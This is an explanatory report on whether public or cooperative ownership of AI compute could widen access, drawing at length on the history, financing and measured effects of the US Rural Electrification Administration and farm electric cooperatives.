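# Public and Cooperative Compute for AI: Lessons from Rural Electrification

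## What is compute, and why compare it with rural electricity?

Compute is the processing power used to build and run artificial intelligence. The word also refers to the machines that supply it, which are specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. A handful of very large companies own most of it. Others rent it, apply for a grant of time on it, or go without, and a growing number of writers ask whether governments or users should own some of it.

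That writing often cites the electrification of rural America. In the mid-1930s few American farms had electricity, because the power companies that served cities saw little profit in serving farms. The federal government responded with cheap loans, many of them to farmer-owned cooperatives.

### What the chips do

Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed to draw video-game scenes. They suit AI because they can do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Compute is often sold and rationed in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Newer chips do several times the work of older ones, so the number of GPUs is a poor measure of compute. The research institute Epoch AI therefore uses H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. In Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Owners*, a million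 of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. The conversion is rough because it relies on peak speeds from specification sheets.

The hardware does two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model by processing vast amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its predictions. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training is a huge upfront expense, while inference costs little per answer but continues for as long as people use the model. In 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference for its users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

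Some developers keep a model's parameters private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines without paying to train it. *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, by Nathan Schneider, who has advised many cooperative start-ups, bases a proposal for universities on these models. Schneider thinks they often trail the leading closed models by only months and would meet most of students' and researchers' needs. Many come from Chinese and European laboratories, but a university running one on its own servers sends those laboratories no data.

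### Who has the compute

Companies are building this hardware at a pace with few peacetime precedents. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP. Worldwide, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. A 100-megawatt site, which is no longer big enough to train a leading model, has a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion in the report's financial model.

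The United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic. Italy, Australia and South Korea had no major publicly known cluster in operation.

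Ownership is just as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that the "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. Epoch AI bases these estimates on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out smuggled chips. It used the same method for both percentages, though, so the rise is probably more reliable than either number.

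Owning chips and using them are different things, and some of the best-known AI developers are tenants. Epoch AI gives these median estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly Amazon and Google |
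| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly the company itself |

The estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total in January at more than 15 million, which needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes. The five developers in the table together probably used under half of the world's supply. Much of the rest ranks advertisements, runs search engines and video recommendations, or is rented to other customers.

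### Three ways to own a utility

The United States has three kinds of electricity company, and all three still operate. An investor-owned utility belongs to its shareholders and exists to make a profit. It is usually a local monopoly, and a state commission regulates its prices.

Governments own other utilities. Many are municipal, and the largest, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), is federal. It has sold wholesale electricity to local utilities in seven states since the New Deal. President Trump appointed most of the current members of its board, which is also its only regulator, as the Nashville station WPLN notes.

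The third kind of utility is the electric cooperative, a non-profit owned by its customers, who elect its board. Cooperatives serve about 12 percent of Americans but cover more than half of the country's land, according to Straight Arrow News. Most deliver power to homes and farms, and many of these local cooperatives jointly own larger ones that run power plants and transmission lines.

People often confuse government ownership with customer ownership. *Recharging America*, an article from Georgetown's law school, describes the rural cooperatives as consumer-owned and, a sentence later, as publicly owned. The two differ in who can remove the people in charge. A cooperative's members can vote out their board, while a household that uses TVA power can, at most, vote for a president who will eventually appoint a different board.

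Compute today is nearly all investor-owned, and no state commission sets its price. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) propose two measures from the utility tradition. The first is a public option, a government service that competes with private ones without replacing them. For AI, this means public data centres, publicly run cloud services and government staff who can build models. The second is regulation of the private owners. Railways were once banned from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, and Sitaraman and Pascal would similarly separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers. They would also require each to serve all customers on equal terms.

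Customer ownership has had less attention in AI, although there is theory to support it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems under rules they make themselves, without privatisation or state control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) extends her account to data, models and compute. Compute fits Ostrom's cases better than data does in one respect, because a GPU-hour that one user takes is unavailable to everyone else, like water from a canal. Of Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions, Garrido-Merchán thinks the one that most sharply separates a commons from a firm or a regulator is that most people living under the rules can take part in changing them.

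### The comparison at its strongest

The argument from electricity starts with private suppliers, which build where returns are highest. In the 1930s that meant towns. Running lines to scattered farms cost a lot per customer, and most utilities doubted they would recover the expense, according to the Richmond Fed. So most farms went without power, however much they would have gained from it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Considering Range of Options to Bring Broadband to Rural America* (2022) reports that only about 10 percent of rural America had electricity when President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, or REA, in 1935.

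Public credit and user ownership together overcame the obstacle. Public credit made capital cheap. User ownership removed the need for a profit and let the people who wanted the line decide whether to build it. The government did not have to run a power company in every county, and because it lent the money, much of it could be repaid.

In the comparison with compute, the unserved customers are university laboratories, rural clinics, small colleges and towns. The owners of compute will serve them only at prices many cannot afford, or on terms they have no say in. The evidence of unmet need is strongest for academics. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the compute available to them has grown far more slowly than industry's, and cites this gap as one reason many professors have gone to work for companies. The argument is that public credit and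 user ownership, which brought electricity to farms, can bring compute to these users too.

The REA had already served as a model for other technologies. Around 2001, *Commonalities* compared the farms of 1936 with rural households waiting for fast internet, and asked who would build where nobody had a profit motive to do so. During the Covid pandemic, a writer for the LPE Project, a blog on law and political economy, made the same comparison for broadband, but argued that federal money would fall short unless it also let communities connect themselves, as the REA had. Schneider (2020) extended the model beyond cables to online platforms in *What the 1930s can teach us about dealing with Big Tech today*, an article for MIT Technology Review. He noted that nearly 900 of the cooperatives still operate and that the federal loan programme now earns more than it costs.

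The most direct statement of the whole comparison for AI comes from a white paper in lesaker, a self-published newsletter with little standing of its own. The paper argues that the cooperative model that brought power, telephones and broadband to rural communities can now bring them AI, and it proposes cooperatives in which each member has one vote.

Frazier (2025), *Your Town Needs AI Experts, Not Just More GPUs*, is a better-known article that draws a much more modest lesson from the REA, about spreading knowledge. Writing for the legal site Lawfare, Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, starts from research led by the economist Jennifer Hunt, which found that growth in AI-related jobs and innovation was 17 percent lower in places more than 125 miles from a centre of AI work. He credits the REA with spreading practical know-how as well as power lines,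 and with helping to double the number of farms with electricity within five years. He therefore proposes an AI extension service, like the advisers the government sends to farmers, along with regional resource centres and standard courses in AI literacy. He also suggests putting research facilities in neglected regions, but does not call for publicly owned compute or loans to cooperatives.

OpenAI cites the same agency as a warning. In a letter to the Department of Energy about building AI data centres on federal land, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the government's "top-down approach" through the REA "ultimately came up short in ways that still affect rural areas today." It gives no example. OpenAI also asks for low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and tax incentives for companies building AI supercomputers, which would keep the REA's cheap credit but leave ownership with private firms. Its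 account of the REA is hard to reconcile with that of the LPE Project's writer, who remembers the agency as letting communities connect themselves.

### Access for whom?

The people who owned a rural electric cooperative's lines also used its power. With compute schemes, the owners and users can be different people. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nine countries that sorted public AI programmes into four types: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, fusion of state and corporation, and public options. A government can therefore spend heavily on "public" AI and own very little of it. Programmes differ as much in the access they promise as in who owns them.

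Most existing public compute programmes promise access to researchers. A research cloud lets scientists apply for a share of publicly funded computing, called an allocation, and use it remotely. The National Science Foundation leads the American one, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), while Europe's EuroHPC initiative pools publicly funded supercomputers for broad access. A programme can be public in this sense whoever owns the hardware. Sitaraman and Pascal objected in 2024 that NAIRR's pilot phase was not truly public, since it depended on the dominant AI firms to contribute compute. A scientist with an allocation is in any case closer to a grant-holder than to a member of a cooperative, because the allocation runs out and the scientist has no vote on the rules.

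Other proposals offer access to communities or institutions, which would join and govern the service together. Schneider wants universities to form a non-profit cooperative that runs open-weight models on shared servers, renting the machines at first and perhaps buying them later. The rural version in lesaker is far smaller, running on two consumer graphics cards at roughly $1,600 to $2,200 each. It would cost $75,000 to $95,000 in its first year, compared with more than $120,000 a year for commercial subscriptions for about 60 professional users. These figures are one newsletter's planning estimates. Speakers at Aspen Digital's *Data Centers & the Future of Community Compute* (2026), an online event in September, ranged from builders of tiny distributed networks to advocates of publicly owned utilities.

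People now use the word "cooperative" more loosely. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) uses "public-compute cooperatives" for schemes such as EuroHPC's AI Factories, which belong to governments rather than their users.

The broadest proposal is to give every citizen access, with no application or membership required. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes making AI an entitlement, supplied by public AI utilities modeled on the smart electricity grid. A public operator would route requests among machines, cap total energy use, and share capacity fairly during shortages. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* gives a political reason for universal access: people without access to the most capable models may lose the means to participate effectively in politics.

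A citizen's entitlement would consist almost entirely of inference, and inference for a whole population takes a lot of compute. OpenAI serves around a billion people. If half of its compute went to them at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's figures for the year suggest, serving them took about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI's total compute.

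## How did the United States bring electricity to its farms?

The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) began in May 1935 under an executive order, as part of a relief programme for the unemployed, with $100 million to lend or give away. Its first administrator, Morris Cooke, was an electrical engineer who had led a study of the actual cost of rural power lines. He insisted that the REA should only lend, and that its projects should be free to hire skilled workers instead of unskilled people from the relief rolls. He got his way by August, and the agency then worked much like a bank, according to its official history, *Rural Lines—USA* (revised 1981).

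### The power companies' offer

Cooke wanted the private companies to do the work. According to the magazine Asterisk, he told the Senate that he meant "to give industry every possible opportunity to do this themselves."

The power companies at first asked for all of the REA's money, though short accounts often say they simply declined it. In 1935 a committee representing most of the industry wrote to Cooke that private companies could absorb the REA's whole fund and spend it on new lines and on credit for farmers buying electrical equipment. The committee also claimed that very few farms with a serious need for electricity lacked it, when about nine in ten of all farms had none.

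Cooke refused, telling the committee that he already had sound projects from public bodies and farm cooperatives. According to *Rural Lines—USA*, the few companies that applied individually had also proposed rates too high for him to consider. *Electrifying Rural America* (Sablik, 2020) adds that the industry's plan cost more than the REA's budget and fell short of the wide coverage the government wanted.

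After that the companies lost interest. Kitchens and Fishback (2013) report in *Flip the Switch*, an economic history of the programme, that many never applied because they expected the REA's demands on rates to make rural lines unprofitable. The companies had been willing to borrow, and the dispute was mostly over what farmers would pay. The historian John Neufeld, whom Sablik cites, thinks weak competition also slowed them. In the 1920s companies had raced to claim cities, but by the 1930s large holding companies controlled many utilities, which felt less pressure to expand into the countryside.

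Cooke next tried city-owned utilities, but state law was an obstacle. In Illinois, custom let a city run a line up to half a mile beyond its limits, but a longer line meant working through many complicated statutes, according to Asterisk. By late 1935 he had turned to the farmers. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 then gave public bodies and non-profit groups preference for the loans, and it authorised $410 million over ten years, according to a document on the history site ExplorePAHistory. Cooperatives received about 90 percent of the money the REA lent in its early years.

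### From a road map to a loan

Farmers knew cooperatives well, but mostly for marketing milk or buying supplies. Only 33 electric cooperatives existed in 1930. Many farmers also distrusted the idea because many agricultural cooperatives had failed in the 1920s.

A project usually began with a few local people who worked without pay. *Rural Lines—USA* describes ten men in a western state who advertised a meeting in the county paper in 1939. So many people came that they had to move to a bigger hall. An REA representative told the men to sign up members at $5 each and said the agency would probably lend them money if they found three members for every mile of line. One winter evening the ten spread road maps over a kitchen table, marked the homes of everyone who had joined, and drew lines between them. Then they went out in pairs to call on the farmers along the route who had not joined.

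The group had to incorporate under state law, elect directors, and hire a lawyer and an engineer. It also needed easements, which are written permissions from landowners to run a line across their property. The REA would not lend money to pay members for easements, because it thought payment clashed with the idea of a cooperative, so volunteers had to ask members to grant them for free. By 1941 they had collected more than a million easements. One farmer who had refused repeatedly agreed after an REA engineer drove him to the dentist. Kitchens and Fishback list easements among the things a group needed before it applied for a loan, while *Rural Lines—USA* puts the main campaign after the REA had approved the loan, so practice probably varied.

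Some people lived too far from the power lines to be connected for the $5 fee alone. A Georgia farmer learned that a line to his house would cost him another $165, so he spent $50 on a new foundation and rolled the house across the fields to the line.

The REA then judged whether the project could support itself financially. Its staff estimated how much power people would use and counted customers per mile. They also asked whether the community was "cooperative-minded," according to the REA's 1941 pamphlet *Electricity for the Farm through REA*. If the assessment was favorable, the loan covered the entire cost of the distribution system. Private contractors bid for the construction and built to the REA's specifications.

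The REA, a federal agency, supervised the cooperatives closely. It had to approve each cooperative's choice of manager and accountant, and it trained them in standard bookkeeping so that it could check whether its loans were sound. It took a mortgage on the lines but never on anyone's farm, so the most a member could lose was the $5 membership fee.

### What the typical loan cost

The REA lent for 25 years at about 3 percent, when private lenders usually charged 6 percent for similar loans. According to Kitchens and Fishback, the typical project borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for about 800 customers. Roughly three-quarters of the customers were farms, and the rest were schools, churches and shops.

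To find the yearly payment, divide the loan by an annuity factor, which is the value today of $1 a year for a fixed number of years:

A(r, n) = (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 3 percent over 25 years the factor is 17.41, so the cooperative pays about $13,200 a year, or $16.50 per customer. At 6 percent the factor is 12.78 and the payment is about $18,000, or $22.50 per customer.

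The same factors measure the subsidy. A private lender who wanted 6 percent would have advanced only 12.78 times $13,200, about $169,000, in return for those yearly payments. The REA advanced $230,000. The difference is worth about 27 percent of the loan, and the general formula is:

Subsidy = 1 − A(6%, 25) / A(3%, 25)

Kitchens and Fishback estimate the subsidy at 18 to 26 percent. Their central estimate is 18.9 percent, which assumes a private interest rate of 5 percent, the going rate for farm mortgages. They use monthly payments, which lowers the result slightly.

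All these figures assume that a private lender would have made the loan. Sablik writes that farmers in North Carolina had been planning electric cooperatives before the REA existed but could not raise the money. For groups like theirs, getting a loan at all probably mattered more than its interest rate.

### Why the wholesale price decided so much

Most cooperatives bought power in bulk and resold it to their members rather than generating it, so their costs depended on a price that someone else set. In the year to June 1940, REA-financed systems bought over 400 million kilowatt-hours for about $4.5 million, or roughly 1.1 cents each. They had 435,600 customers midway through that year, according to the Rural Electrification Administration's *A Brief History of the Rural Electric and Telephone Programs* (1990). That is about 900 kilowatt-hours per customer, at a wholesale cost of about $10.

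At that level of use, the typical project would buy about 720,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If its supplier charged two-thirds of a cent more per kilowatt-hour, the bill would rise by $4,800, which equals the entire yearly saving from borrowing at 3 percent instead of 6. The REA therefore refused loans where the wholesale price was too high, and Cooke was turning down applications for this reason as early as 1935.

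The REA said that power made up about 75 percent of its borrowers' payments, a figure that Kitchens and Fishback repeat. That figure probably leaves out loan repayments, because at $10 for power and $16.50 for repayment per customer, power would be less than 40 percent of the two combined.

The sellers had a strong bargaining position, and many were the same companies that had not wanted to serve farms. Private utilities supplied 53 percent of the power in 1940, the TVA 22 percent, and city plants and other public bodies the rest. REA staff negotiated alongside the cooperatives and wrote a standard contract to keep out damaging clauses. If a group could not get a rate of about 1 cent, the agency would lend it money to build its own generating station. The agency rarely had to do this, and by February 1941 it had committed only 3 percent of its lending to generating plants. According to *Rural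 Lines—USA*, suggesting such a loan was sometimes enough to bring a company's price down. Sablik also thinks the threat worked, though neither account gives figures on how often.

### Cheaper lines

A cooperative with three customers per mile could not afford the kind of lines that power companies built in towns. Everyone agrees that the REA made lines much cheaper, but accounts differ on the original price.

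| Source | Cost per mile before | Cost per mile under the REA |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchens and Fishback | $2,000 | $850 |
| *Rural Lines—USA* | $1,500 to $2,000 | $941 by the end of 1936, under $825 in 1939 |
| *Electricity for the Farm through REA* | $1,500 to $2,000 | Under $800 by 1941 |
| Sablik | About $2,000 (companies' estimate) | Under $825 by the end of the 1930s |
| Asterisk | $1,356 (companies' lowest estimate) | $850 in 1937 |

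The later figures are consistent, since the cost kept falling. The earlier ones measure different things. The $2,000 is the top of a range for older lines, while $1,356 is the companies' lowest estimate for a new line when the REA was starting out. The lower figure is the fairer comparison and gives a saving of 37 percent instead of 57.

Even so, the 37 percent reduction cuts the loan for 250 miles by $126,500, which at 3 percent interest saves each customer about $9 a year. Borrowing at 3 percent instead of 6 saved each customer $6 a year. In 1990 the REA told Congress that innovative construction, the cooperatives and access to capital had made the programme possible, and that subsidised interest had not. The agency was defending its budget and had good reason to play down the subsidy, but the figures for the 1930s partly support its claim.

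Much of the saving came from poles. Stronger wire could span longer gaps, so engineers cut the poles from about 30 a mile to 18. (Kitchens and Fishback say that the gaps doubled, but those pole counts imply that they grew by about two-thirds.) Engineers also dropped the crossarm from ordinary lines and standardised the equipment. Builders copied the car assembly line, but moved the workers instead of the product. A truck drove slowly along the route while a boy in the back threw out a stake every 300 feet, measuring with a rope. Separate crews followed to dig the holes, attach the hardware, raise the poles and string the wire. On a good day they finished three miles.

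These lines were lighter than those in towns, and the REA worried about how they would hold up. In the winter of 1938, a record sleet storm in eastern Iowa brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles and broke telephone wires in over 200,000 places, while the REA-financed lines had 200 breaks and one snapped pole. *Rural Lines—USA* treats this as proof of the design, but it does not say how many miles of each kind of line were in the storm's path, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

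### A law for cooperatives to organise under

In most states the law neither prohibited farmers from forming electric cooperatives nor provided for them. It was unclear how a cooperative should incorporate, what it should pay in place of taxes, and whether the state commission that regulated power companies should regulate it too. In 1936 most states required a cooperative to get a certificate from the commission before it put up a line, according to *Getting a Legal Foothold*, an article on the cooperatives' early history.

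In 1937 the REA's lawyers drafted the Electric Cooperative Corporation Act, a model law for states to copy. It gave each member one vote and exempted cooperatives from regulation by state commissions. The lawyers argued that customers needed no protection from a company they owned, since it sold power at cost, and that regulation would slow construction and delay repayment. The exemption left members as the main check on their own boards, and they were not always an effective one.

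By 1940, 23 states had passed the model law, and groups elsewhere adapted older laws on farm cooperatives. Sources disagree on whether cooperatives could force a landowner to accept a line. Asterisk lists this power, eminent domain, among the common features of the new state laws, but Kitchens and Fishback write that applicants often lacked it. Both could be right, because the laws varied and many groups organised before their state had passed a new law.

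### Spite lines

The companies first fought back by sending representatives to the meetings to ask loaded questions about what would happen to a farmer if the cooperative defaulted. He would lose only his $5, but the fear stalled some cooperatives and stopped others from forming. Companies also bought newspaper advertisements, wrote to farmers, and sponsored professors to tell them that cooperatives could not work. They lobbied for heavy taxes on cooperatives too.

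The power companies' most damaging tactic was the "spite line." Once a cooperative had organised, a company would quickly build a line to the most profitable customers in the area and leave the rest. This worked because the 1936 Act allowed loans only for people who had no supply from a power station, and most states barred cooperatives from territory that a company already served.

The typical project had 800 customers on 250 miles of line, or 3.2 per mile, and the REA looked for about three. If a spite line took just over 50 of those customers and the cooperative still needed the same route, the project would fall below that threshold. If it took 200, the remaining 600 would each owe $22 a year on the loan, nearly as much as if they had borrowed at 6 percent. The companies took the denser areas, which cooperatives counted on to help pay for the scattered farms beyond them.

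Farmers on a spite line did get electricity, often from a company that had ignored them for years. In its 1941 pamphlet, the REA even claimed credit for prompting private companies to build in places they had neglected.

### Selling electricity to people who had none

Farmers with electricity did not necessarily use much of it. This mattered to the lender because the cooperative owed the same yearly payment however much power it sold. At 900 kilowatt-hours per customer, the $16.50 repayment adds 1.8 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. If use doubles, it adds 0.9 cents.

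The industry had doubted that farmers would buy enough. Its own trade body had sponsored a trial in the 1920s near Red Wing, Minnesota, where a six-mile line served 20 farms, and farmers there reported higher productivity and happier lives. But the companies supplied the power free, according to Sablik, so the trial could not show what farmers would pay. (*Rural Lines—USA* mentions rising electric bills at Red Wing, which is hard to square with that.)

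In their 1935 letter to Cooke, the companies had argued that the farmer's real difficulty was paying for wiring and appliances. Congress agreed, and the 1936 Act allowed loans for both. The REA made five-year loans to cooperatives, which lent their members up to 80 percent of the cost of wiring, usually at 6 percent interest. Wiring a farm cost about $70, or $55 if neighbours joined a group plan. A member who borrowed 80 percent of the $55 would repay a little over $10 a year. By February 1941, wiring and plumbing loans made up about 2 percent of the money the REA had committed.

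The REA also taught people how they could use electricity. From 1938 it toured 20 states with a tent show, the "REA circus," where crowds of 500 to 800 watched demonstrations of chick brooders, electric motors and cooking roast dinners. The New York Times noted in 1940 that the show was also meant to attract customers, so that the government could be surer of repayment.

In one project's first year, 84 percent of members bought irons and radios, but only 16 percent bought electric water pumps. Most early purchases were for the house, and people were slower to buy the farm machinery that the REA promoted. Electricity use still rose, and in 1945 customers of REA-financed systems averaged about 1,700 kilowatt-hours, nearly twice the 1940 figure. The economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram, whose 2020 article Sablik summarises, think credit for wiring and appliances was crucial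 to the American programme's success and electrification in other countries suffered for lack of it.

### Easier loans from 1944

Under the 1936 Act the interest rate followed what the government paid on its long-term debt, so it changed from year to year. *Rural Lines—USA* gives a range of 2.46 to 3 percent. In September 1944 Congress fixed the rate at 2 percent and extended the longest term from 25 years to 35. The U.S. Congress's *Department of Agriculture Organic Act of 1944* (1944) also gave existing borrowers the lower rate on whatever they still owed and allowed the REA to give them longer to repay. This probably explains why Sablik reports a rate of 2 percent for a North Carolina loan from the 1930s. The same law made permanent the REA's lending authority, which would otherwise have expired in 1946. When Congress acted, more than half of the country's farms still had no power.

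On the new terms, the $230,000 project would have cost about $9,200 a year, or $11.50 per customer instead of $16.50. The government paid roughly 2 percent to borrow in 1944, so at first the REA was more or less passing on that rate. Interest rates then rose, but the REA kept lending at 2 percent. By the subsidy formula, a 2 percent loan carried a subsidy of 42 percent of the amount lent, compared with a private loan at 6 percent over the same 35 years.

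At the end of 1972 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would charge 5 percent interest on rural electrification loans. More than 3,000 people wrote to complain. Congress made 5 percent the standard rate in 1973 but kept a 2 percent rate for some borrowers. In 1981 it ended the 2 percent rate except in cases of hardship.

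## Did cooperatives and public power spread access?

In 1925, 3.2 percent of American farms had electricity, and by 1954, 93 percent did. Kitchens and Fishback write that over 90 percent had it by 1950, which is a little early. USDA's *Farmers and Farm Production in the United States*, a report on the 1954 farm census, gives 78.3 percent for 1950. Figures for other years come from Gaines and Davis (1952), *Electricity on farms in the clay hills area of Mississippi*, and from the Census of Agriculture's *Farm Facilities Roads and Farm Machinery*, which covers counts from 1945 and earlier.

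| Year | Farms with electricity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 3.2% | Kitchens and Fishback |
| 1930 | 10% | Kitchens and Fishback |
| 1935 | 11% | Gaines and Davis |
| 1940 | 33% | Census of Agriculture |
| 1945 | 46% | Gaines and Davis |
| 1950 | 78% | USDA |
| 1954 | 93% | USDA |

The 1940 figure is slightly too high for this purpose because it includes about 180,000 farms that had electricity but reported no power line within a quarter of a mile. Most of them probably ran their own generators.

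### How many farms would have got power anyway?

Between 1925 and 1930, before any federal programme existed, the share of farms with power rose by about 1.4 percentage points a year. The Depression then almost stopped this growth. If the companies had resumed their earlier pace from 1935, about 37 percent of farms would have had power in 1954.

That projection is probably too low. Farm incomes recovered during the war, and the number of farms was shrinking, which raises the percentage with power even if no new lines are built. In the Mississippi hills that Gaines and Davis studied, the number of sharecropped units halved between 1930 and 1950. But even at twice the companies' earlier pace, more than a third of farms would still have been without power in 1954.

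The REA's direct share of the new connections is uncertain. Kitchens and Fishback report that its lines had connected over 956,000 farms by 1940, but the agency counted only 435,600 customers at the end of 1939, and about a quarter of those were not farms. The $227 million that the REA lent in its first five years was also too little to connect 956,000 farms. At $230,000 for a typical project of 800 customers, it would pay for about 790,000 customers, of which about 590,000 would be farms. The 956,000 may include farms that the REA expected to reach later.

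The number of farms on power lines rose by 1.1 million, from about 750,000 in 1935 to 1.85 million in 1940. On these figures, the REA's lines served between 30 and 55 percent of the newly connected farms, and private companies and cities served the rest. Some private building, including the spite lines, was a response to the REA, so the programme led to more connections than its own lines provided.

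### What the loans did for farm counties

Kitchens and Fishback asked what happened to the places that borrowed. They studied 1,377 counties with fewer than 20,000 people, in the states where most of the early projects were. For each county they took the change in an outcome, such as farm output, between about 1930 and 1940, and tested whether it was larger where the REA had lent more per farm:

ln Y(1940) − ln Y(1930) = α + β × (REA loans per farm) + controls + error

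Y is the outcome, and β is the proportional change in Y associated with each extra dollar lent per farm. Using changes instead of levels removes the effect of anything fixed about a county, such as its soil. The controls cover each county's starting conditions and the money it received from other New Deal programmes, such as grants to farmers for taking land out of production.

The main problem with this design is that the REA did not choose counties at random. It preferred projects near the existing grid, because long lines cost more and lost power, and those places might have done better even without its loans. Kitchens and Fishback therefore digitised a 1935 map of the grid and controlled for each county's distance to the nearest generating station and transmission line. But these distances explain only 3.3 percent of the variation in loans per farm. Controlling for them does not correct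 for the other causes, which may include how well local farmers organised and whether their state had a suitable law.

Their placebo test is more reassuring. Loans made after 1935 cannot have affected growth in the 1920s, so if the counties that later borrowed were growing differently then, something other than the loans set them apart. With controls, Kitchens and Fishback found no significant difference. However, they could run the test on only some of the outcomes, and it would not detect counties that recovered faster from the Depression for reasons unrelated to the loans.

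The average loan in a borrowing county was $77 per farm, in 1967 dollars. These are the estimated effects of a loan that size:

| Outcome | Effect of the average loan |
|---|---|
| Total value of farm output | +3.1% |
| Value of output per farm | +5.4% |
| Value of farmland and buildings per acre | +4.6% |
| Value of machinery per farm | about +4% |
| Retail sales per person | +3.1% |
| Days farmers worked off the farm | about −3% |
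| Infant mortality | about −4% |

Most of the gains in farm output and land values were avoided losses. Total farm output fell by about 13 percent in the borrowing counties over the decade, and Kitchens and Fishback estimate that it would have fallen by about 16 percent without the loans. They also describe this three-point difference as preventing a 23.9 percent larger decline. They found no significant effect on population or the number of farms. Annual retail earnings fell slightly where the REA lent more.

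These estimates cover only the first few years. The loans run to June 1939 and the outcomes date from 1939 or 1940, so some lines had barely come into use. Private companies also supplied some electricity in the comparison counties, so the estimates probably understate the effect of electricity itself.

### Almost everyone paid the money back

By the end of 1942, borrowers had fully repaid 37 percent of REA loans and were ahead of schedule on another 53 percent. Some of the repaid loans were probably five-year wiring loans. Only 3 percent of borrowers were behind on interest and 0.7 percent on principal. In 1960, less than 1 percent of REA loans were more than 30 days late.

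Other federal lenders of the period did much worse. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which refinanced about a million mortgages, foreclosed on a fifth of them and lost about 2 percent of what it lent. The Bureau of Reclamation charged irrigation districts no interest and eventually forgave the principal on many projects.

Kitchens and Fishback conclude that the programme cost taxpayers relatively little, even though the low interest rate was worth nearly a fifth of a typical loan. Private lenders charge more partly to cover the risk of default, and hardly any REA borrowers defaulted. The REA also lent at roughly the rate the government paid to borrow, so its main expenses were engineering, advice and training. Their conclusion applies to the loans of the 1930s, because the later 2 percent loans cost the government money even when every borrower paid on time.

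### A head start that lasted for decades

In *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, Lewis and Severnini (2017) followed 2,162 rural counties from 1930 to 2000. They measured each county's access to electricity by the distance from its centre to the nearest large power station. More than 600 of these stations opened between 1930 and 1960, and farms near a new one were more likely to get power.

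This method works only if builders did not choose their sites with nearby farms in mind. There is good evidence that they did not. A 30-megawatt coal station burned over 500 tons of coal a day and needed large amounts of cooling water, so builders went where fuel and water were cheap. Rural customers used less than a tenth of a typical station's output. In 1930, the counties that later got a station nearby were also much like the others.

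In the short run, better access raised farm employment, farm population and farm revenue. Manufacturing lost about as many jobs as farming gained, so total employment hardly changed. Local wages hardly changed either, but land and house prices rose.

Lewis and Severnini used the rise in land prices to estimate what electricity was worth to farm families. The reasoning is that if electricity makes a place better to live and farm in, people will pay more for land there. In their data, having a large power station 10 miles closer raised farmland values by 0.45 percent and the share of farms with electricity by about a third of a percentage point. Dividing the first number by the second gives the effect of going from no access to full access, which they multiply by the acreage of an average county and the yearly value of an acre:

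(0.0045 / 0.0034) × 306,245 acres × $11.35 ≈ $4.6 million per county per year

That is about $2,400 per farm in 1990 dollars, or 24 percent of a typical farm's annual income. They attribute about 60 percent of the benefit to better living conditions and the rest to more productive farming. Pumped water, for instance, saved a typical household a mile of walking every day, which farm output doesn't measure. This helps explain how a family could value electricity so highly when the loans raised output per farm by only about 5 percent.

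The 24 percent is probably too high. A station 10 miles closer connected very few extra farms, so the calculation divides by a tiny number, and if the station also raised land prices in other ways, the result would be much too high. The price of generators is another reason to doubt the estimate. Lewis and Severnini report that a small diesel generator cost $2,300 to $5,200 and at least $500 a year to run, and that fewer than 4 percent of farms owned one in 1930. If electricity was worth $2,400 a year to a family, even the most expensive of these would have paid for itself in about three years. Either farmers could not borrow the money, or a one-kilowatt generator was a poor substitute for a power line, or the estimate is too high.

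Their conclusion that the lines were worth building does not depend on the exact gain per farm. The REA got the cost of a mile of line below $7,200 in the same dollars, and three farms on that mile gaining $2,400 each would have matched that cost in one year. If the true gain was a fifth as large, it would have taken five years, not counting the cost of wiring and power.

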